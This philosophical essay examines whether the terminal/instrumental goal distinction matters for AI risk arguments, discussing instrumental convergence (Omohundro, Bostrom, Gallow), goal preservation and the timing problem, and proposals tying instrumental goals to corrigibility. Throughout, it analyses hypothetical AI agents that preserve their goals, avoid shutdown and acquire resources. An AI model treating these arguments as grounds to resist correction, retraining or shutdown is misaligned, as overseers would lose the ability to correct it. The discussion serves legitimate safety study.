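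Her taste depends on success, but it changes in response to experience rather than to what she is told. At any given moment it passes the tests for a terminal goal, because she can enjoy the shape without believing anything about winning, and she might set it up on a board at home just to look at it. Over ten years, though, it behaves more like a means. The division into two kinds fits such values badly if it is supposed to hold for a lifetime, but it fits better if we say which period we are asking about.

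This also complicates the belief-change argument. Someone who told the player about the program's proof, and asked her the next day whether she still admired the shape, would classify her taste as terminal and might expect it to last. Someone who waited two years to ask could conclude the opposite. Ruth's love of the piano might be similar. She doesn't play for applause now, but she might never have come to love the piano if audiences had talked through her playing every night for twenty years.

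Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, describes a similar relationship on a much longer timescale. Eating poisonous berries kills animals, so they have evolved a dislike of bitter tastes that makes them spit the berries out before the poison can kill them. Following the psychologist Donald Campbell, Heylighen calls this dislike a *vicarious selector* because it stands in for natural selection. Selectors that evolved later tend to be more abstract and to work further in advance. For instance, an animal that can imagine the pain of walking into a thorn bush can avoid the bush without feeling the pain first.

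An animal's dislike of bitter berries exists because it helped the animal's ancestors survive, but the animal needn't avoid the berries as a means to survival. It needn't want to survive, or have any idea that bitterness is a sign of poison. Heylighen notes that selectors such as taste can go wrong, as when an animal eats a fruit that is sweet but poisonous. The animal wants something sweet even when sweetness doesn't bring its usual benefit, so the wish is terminal judged by what it depends on now, although evolution produced it because of what it led to.

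Heylighen also denies that these selectors ever combine into a single utility function. Taste, hormones, the immune system, learned feelings and social norms each assess a different part of an animal's or a person's situation. When they conflict in a person, something like a discussion follows, with no common scale to settle it. He argues that the things people care about interact in so many ways that nobody could calculate one number for every outcome. If he is right, a simple decision-maker with a utility for each outcome is a poor model of people. But some of their wants could still depend on other wants. Tom may have no set rate at which he would trade the taste of spinach for his brother's company, and still want each for its own sake.

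Heylighen makes a different distinction, between inherent values and acquired preferences. Inherent values come from a living body's need to maintain itself. He thinks that language models, which have no such need, have only preferences acquired from human writing and feedback, and that these are less persistent than biological values.

Allport's work suggests an objection to using origins in this way. The sailor acquired his longing for the sea on the job, yet it outlasted everything that had caused it. We may therefore learn little about how firmly a motive holds now from how it began. Heylighen could answer that an acquired human motive still draws its strength from the drives of a living body. That would be a claim about what sustains the motive now, so he would need to show that the longing fades when those drives are satisfied. But the sailor wanted the sea more than before after he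 had become a rich banker with plenty to eat.

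## Which arguments about AI goals depend on the distinction

Several well-known arguments about powerful AI systems begin with the systems' terminal goals. To see how much the word "terminal" matters, we can replace "terminal goal" with "the standard the agent currently uses to choose" and check whether the argument still works. Helen's standard for choosing lunch is her health, and Tom's is taste. A chess program that plays whichever move gets the highest score also has a standard, though few people would say it values anything for its own sake. If we know an agent's current standard, we know how it ranks its options now, but not how it feels about them or whether the ranking will last.

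### Why different goals call for the same means

In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that almost any efficient goal-directed system would try to improve itself, keep its goal from changing, gain resources and avoid destruction, even if nobody programmed it to. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) explains that destruction would prevent a system from making further progress toward almost any goal.

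Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned this into the *instrumental convergence thesis*. Some means would raise an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. For example, having more computers and staying in working order would help an AI whether its only final goal was to count the grains of sand on Boracay, calculate the digits of pi or make paperclips.

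Omohundro called such tendencies "drives", but Bostrom thinks that word wrongly suggests an inner urge. Most people feel no drive to file their tax returns, but they do it to avoid trouble that would get in the way of their other aims.

The argument requires a ranking of outcomes, but no special attitude toward them. Suppose an agent has to go through one of two doors. The first leads to outcome A, while the second lets it choose among B, C and D. If we rank the four outcomes at random, the best one will be behind the second door three times out of four, so an agent that chooses by the ranking will usually go that way. This is true whether the agent loves the best outcome or is following a customer's list.

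In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow used decision theory to study agents with randomly selected desires. He found that rationality still biases them toward choices that leave less to chance, preserve their desires and give them more choices later, but not toward survival. *The Veto Variable* (2026) quotes his conclusion that we should not give "better than even odds" that such an agent will promote its own survival. This conclusion may depend partly on which outcomes we list, since a world without the agent can also turn out in many ways, and an agent with random desires might like one of those best. A critic objected online that Gallow's simplest model gives the agent no chance to improve its position for later, which is the usual reason to expect it to protect itself. The two sides disagree about which rankings and choices to model, and neither needs to say whether the agent values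 anything for its own sake.

How far ahead a goal reaches matters much more than whether the agent pursues it for its own sake. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation starts from a goal that extends some way into the future. If Tom cared only about enjoying today's lunch, he would want that for its own sake, but it would give him no reason to be alive tomorrow. Helen's wish to be healthy at eighty gives her a reason to stay alive until then. An instrumental goal can have the same effect. Someone who has to keep a warehouse running for ten years will need electricity whether he does it because he loves the work or because he is paid.

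The replacement also avoids a difficulty about what it means to bring a goal closer. Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024) that Bostrom's argument requires an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. It could mean raising the probability of achieving the goal, but an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible never simply achieves its goal. With a numerical ranking, we can instead ask whether a means raises the agent's expected utility.

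*Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* follows Gallow in separating the claim that certain means are useful for many goals from the claim that superintelligent agents will pursue them. The second claim doesn't follow from the first alone, because it also depends on how rational the agents are and which goals they are likely to have.

### Whether a rational agent keeps its goals

Bostrom argues that an agent has a reason to prevent changes to its present final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. He restricts this to final goals because an intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals when it learns something new. The replacement can account for this restriction, even though the restriction seems to require the distinction. For example, Helen uses health as the standard for deciding whether to drop spinach, but not the other way around.

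In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), Häggström imagines a paperclip-making AI wondering whether to devote itself to preserving ecosystems instead. It should ask which choice would lead to more paperclips, and the answer will usually be to keep its current goal.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish *means-rationality* (adopting suitable means to one's ends) from *ends-rationality* (choosing one's ends for good reasons). Bostrom's thesis concerns only means-rationality. They argue that abandoning a goal is not a failure to take a required means to any goal the agent has.

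In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. She knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. On Monday she paints half the wall and doesn't press the button, and on Tuesday she leaves the other half white. It is hard to name a day on which she neglects the means to a goal she has, because on Monday she does all the painting she can, and on Tuesday she no longer wants a blue wall.

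The obvious answer is Monday, when she decided not to press the button. She still wanted a blue wall and could foresee that she wouldn't get one. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) already made this point about machines. An AI considering a change of goal still has its present goal, so it will judge the change by that goal.

Southan and his colleagues anticipate this. They agree that it would normally be irrational for Marian to make sure she lacks something she needs, for instance by throwing away her brushes. But they make an exception when the thing she needs is the goal itself, because once she has lost the goal, she can't fail at it by leaving the wall unfinished. A critic replied that means-rationality concerns whether Marian takes the necessary means, and she can neglect those on Monday even if she has no goal left to fail at on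 Tuesday. The critic seems right, because on Monday Marian wants the wall blue, and letting the goal lapse would leave it half white just as throwing away the brushes would.

Another response is that someone can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment during it, an idea of the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum's that Andreou (2023) discusses. A man who means to learn Italian but watches television every evening might be an example, since no single evening makes much difference. But he keeps his goal all year, whereas Marian's ends on Monday night. The idea helps only if a goal she has given up can still count against what she does on Tuesday.

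### Judging tomorrow by today's standard

For example, suppose a robot whose goal is to make paperclips makes 10 a day. Tonight it can keep that goal or switch to the goal of sitting still, which would give it a score of 1,000 for each day it sat still. Either way, it makes 10 paperclips today.

| What the robot counts | If it keeps its goal | If it switches | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both days, by today's standard | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 0 = 10 | Keeps its goal |
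| Each day, by that day's standard | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 1,000 = 1,010 | Switches |
| Today only, by today's standard | 10 | 10 | Has no reason to choose |
| Failures at a goal it has at the time | 0 | 0 | Has no reason to choose |

Suppose V₀ is the robot's present standard, Vₜ is its standard on day t, and sₜ is the state of the world that day. The robot in the first row maximises the expected total of V₀(sₜ), while the robot in the second row maximises the expected total of Vₜ(sₜ). One reader noted that an agent like the second would want to give itself very easy goals immediately.

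Readers suspected that the timing argument assumed an agent like the one in the second or third row. One of its proponents denied this, saying that the argument concerns only whether dropping a goal leaves the agent with a failure, which corresponds to the last row. But an agent that judged by the last row would care more about not failing than about paperclips, and it could avoid all failure by giving up every goal. If it really wants paperclips, and wants them tomorrow as well as today, it will judge as in the first row.

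In the same discussion, the proponent agreed that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and said that the argument was not a prediction that AIs will change their goals. Most of Bostrom's case is therefore unaffected, because he wanted to predict what agents would do. An agent that ranks its options by its current standard will usually keep that standard, even if philosophers conclude that abandoning it would not be irrational.

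But it won't always do so. Bostrom himself lists several reasons for an agent to change its final goals. For example, it might start to value keeping its promises for their own sake, and let others verify this, so that they would make deals with it. It might also delete part of its goal if that part took up a lot of storage and would hardly ever affect a choice. In another of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI kidnaps the paperclip maker and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. If refusing would lead to fewer paperclips than obeying, the paperclip maker's present goal gives it a reason to drop that goal.

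The argument also covers only changes that the agent can foresee and prevent. If Ngo is right that strategies gradually turn into goals, an agent could end up with a new standard without deciding to adopt one.

### Caring as Gandhi cared about murder

One reader thought the dispute was largely about words. They would say that an agent has a terminal goal if it cares about something as Gandhi cared about avoiding murder, or as an egoist cares about his own pleasure. Gandhi would presumably have refused a drug that would make him want to kill, because he could foresee that he would then murder people. An agent that gave up a goal as readily as Marian did would not have cared about it in this way.

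The proponent of the timing argument preferred to use "terminal" for any goal that isn't instrumental. Gandhi's belief that murder was wrong may have given him a reason to go on opposing it. But the convergence thesis is supposed to apply to any superintelligence, including one with no moral beliefs. The proponent imagined an altruist called Ally, an egoist called Egon and an AI that wants to destroy buildings, and saw no reason for any of them to protect a goal just because it was terminal.

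If we reserve "terminal goal" for goals that an agent would protect, then agents will protect their terminal goals by definition, but we would still need to find out whether AIs will have any. The reader accepted this and argued that AIs probably will, because people have such goals, current AI systems seem to, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems without them. The proponent found this plausible, but noted that it relies on assumptions about which systems people are likely to build. Bostrom and Omohundro had hoped to avoid such assumptions.

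Even ordinary people have more reason to protect some terminal goals than others. Tom has little reason to protect his taste for spinach, because he wants to eat it only as long as he likes it. A father who wants his daughter to be safe would refuse a drug that made him indifferent to her, because she would then be in more danger. Both goals are terminal, but only the father uses his current goal to judge a future in which he no longer has it. Helen wants spinach only as a means to something else, yet she would turn down a hypnotist's offer to put her off it.

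The argument for goal preservation is clearer if we replace "for its own sake" with two conditions. An agent has a reason to protect a goal if its current standard also applies to times when it might have a different standard, and if losing the goal would lead to worse results by its current standard. The phrase doesn't tell us whether either condition holds.

### Whether instrumental goals are friendlier

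Wentworth and Lorell rely more heavily on the distinction in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* (2025). They think an AI would be safer if all its goals resembled instrumental ones.

Wentworth and Lorell ask us to imagine someone who wants to bake a chocolate cake and cares about nothing else. He wouldn't mind if the oven melted after the cake was done. He has milk, eggs and flour but no cocoa powder, so he goes out to buy some. In doing so, he has to avoid smashing the eggs or melting the oven, because then he couldn't bake the cake. They conclude that an instrumental goal, unlike a terminal one, comes with implicit constraints against making the agent's other subgoals much harder to achieve.

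But while the baker is buying cocoa, he still chooses according to what the cake needs, so he protects the eggs. Someone who wanted both cocoa and eggs for their own sake would be just as careful with the eggs. A man kept awake by a car alarm, however, may need only silence. Silencing the alarm is an instrumental goal, yet he might take a hammer to the car. As one reader suggested, the baker may be careful mainly because his goal gives him several subgoals, none important enough to override the rest.

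In their second example, a customer orders a chocolate cake from a chef who cares only about the restaurant's long-term success. The chef doesn't know what people will order tomorrow, so he avoids wasting ingredients or damaging tools that any of tomorrow's dishes might require. He also works with other chefs, so if he uses some eggs, he puts the rest back where the others will look or tells them where the eggs are. Nearly every dish requires clean plates and counter space. A chef who cared only about this cake might take as much of both as he could, but this chef leaves them free for the others and wipes down a counter when he has a moment.

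Wentworth and Lorell think this resembles *corrigibility*, roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. The main objection is that the chefs all want the restaurant to succeed. Two agents who know they want the same outcome will want to coordinate and make their actions easy to follow, whether or not their immediate goals are instrumental.

We can test this by changing one thing at a time. Suppose a chef from a rival restaurant borrows the kitchen to bake a cake for a competition. He wants the cake only for the prize money, but he has no reason to put the eggs back. Now suppose two sisters want to bake a cake together for its own sake and care about nothing else. Each will still tell the other where the eggs are, because they share an end. Wentworth and Lorell themselves say that the chef in their example might be perfectly happy to harm a taxi driver in another city.

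### An agent with no terminal goal

One proposal for extending the chef's good behaviour to strangers is an AI that avoids interfering with whatever nearly everyone needs. In the restaurant, a chef who never blocked anyone's access to plates, counters and money would rarely obstruct anyone's plans, whatever those plans were. An AI that avoided such interference everywhere might not need a terminal goal.

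A reader predicted that such an AI would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots, since those are useful for almost anything. Wentworth replied that it would do so only if this didn't typically interfere with other subgoals. He sees each instrumental goal as a problem to solve under constraints, and hopes that roughly the same constraints apply to many different terminal goals. If so, designers could give an AI the constraints without choosing its terminal goal.

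But the AI would then use its top-level goal and constraints as its standard for choosing, and it wouldn't pursue them for the sake of anything else, which makes them a terminal goal by the usual definition. The baker's constraints follow from his wanting a cake, whereas the AI's designers would have to supply its constraints. The proposal may still be good, but it is about what to include in the standard, and calling the result "instrumental" doesn't add anything to that standard.

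The constraints may also not suit every situation. A head chef might close the restaurant for a month to add more seats, which would stop all the other chefs from cooking. She may decide the closure is worthwhile if she weighs it against the restaurant's long-term success. An agent that has only a rule against obstructing other people's subgoals can't make that comparison. Another reader suggested that an agent could use prices instead of strict rules, charging itself for every egg and every hour of counter space, and Wentworth considered this much the same idea. Prices would allow the renovation if it brought in enough, but someone would still have to decide what a month of cooking is worth.

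It is also unclear whose subgoals count. One commenter was camping in the woods when a friend began playing loud dance music in the middle of the night. The others thought it was harmless because nobody else was around for hundreds of metres, but the commenter worried about the sleeping squirrels and pigeons. They could all have agreed not to obstruct anyone's subgoals and still disagreed about the music. In a war, moreover, each side often sets out to obstruct the other's subgoals.

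### Ends that people impose

Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, traces an AI system's ends to how people design, train, deploy and use it. On Aristotle's view, an oak grows by its own nature, but a bed is for sleeping on only because people built it for that. Fourie thinks AI systems are more like the bed. When he says a system "pursues" something, he is only describing how it functions.

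Once people have imposed an end, some means become necessary to it. Aristotle called this *hypothetical necessity*. Anyone who wants a house needs bricks or something like them, although nothing in the nature of bricks makes them turn into a house. If engineers reward a system for planning far ahead and then run it where resources are scarce, it may have to acquire resources, although nobody asked it to. Fourie thinks that other behaviour of this kind arises by accident, as when a man goes to the market for vegetables and meets someone who owes him money. He concludes that developers should manage instrumental goals, since they can't remove them as though they were bugs.

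This account doesn't require an AI to value anything for its own sake, but it does assume that we can tell an AI's end from what people imposed on it. The CoinRun program is a counterexample, because its designers rewarded it for getting the coin but it kept running to the right. If we had inferred its needs from its designers' end, we would have been wrong about what it would do. Fourie allows that training, deployment and users may impose conflicting ends. To predict the system's behaviour, we would then have to find its current standard, meaning whichever of those ends it actually chooses by.

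The accidental cases are not really instrumental goals, either. The man didn't go to the market to collect his debt, so if the market had been closed, he would have had no reason to look for his debtor elsewhere. Likewise, an AI that gained extra computing power by accident would have had no reason to look for another way of getting it if the first had failed.

Fourie suggests that, in the short term, developers could make AI systems plan less far ahead, which would reduce their need to acquire resources or protect themselves. This fits the argument about convergent means, since a system that ranks only the next hour's events has little reason to secure its electricity for next year. Shortening the planning horizon should work whatever attitude the system has to its goals. But such a system would be of little use for a project that takes a year.
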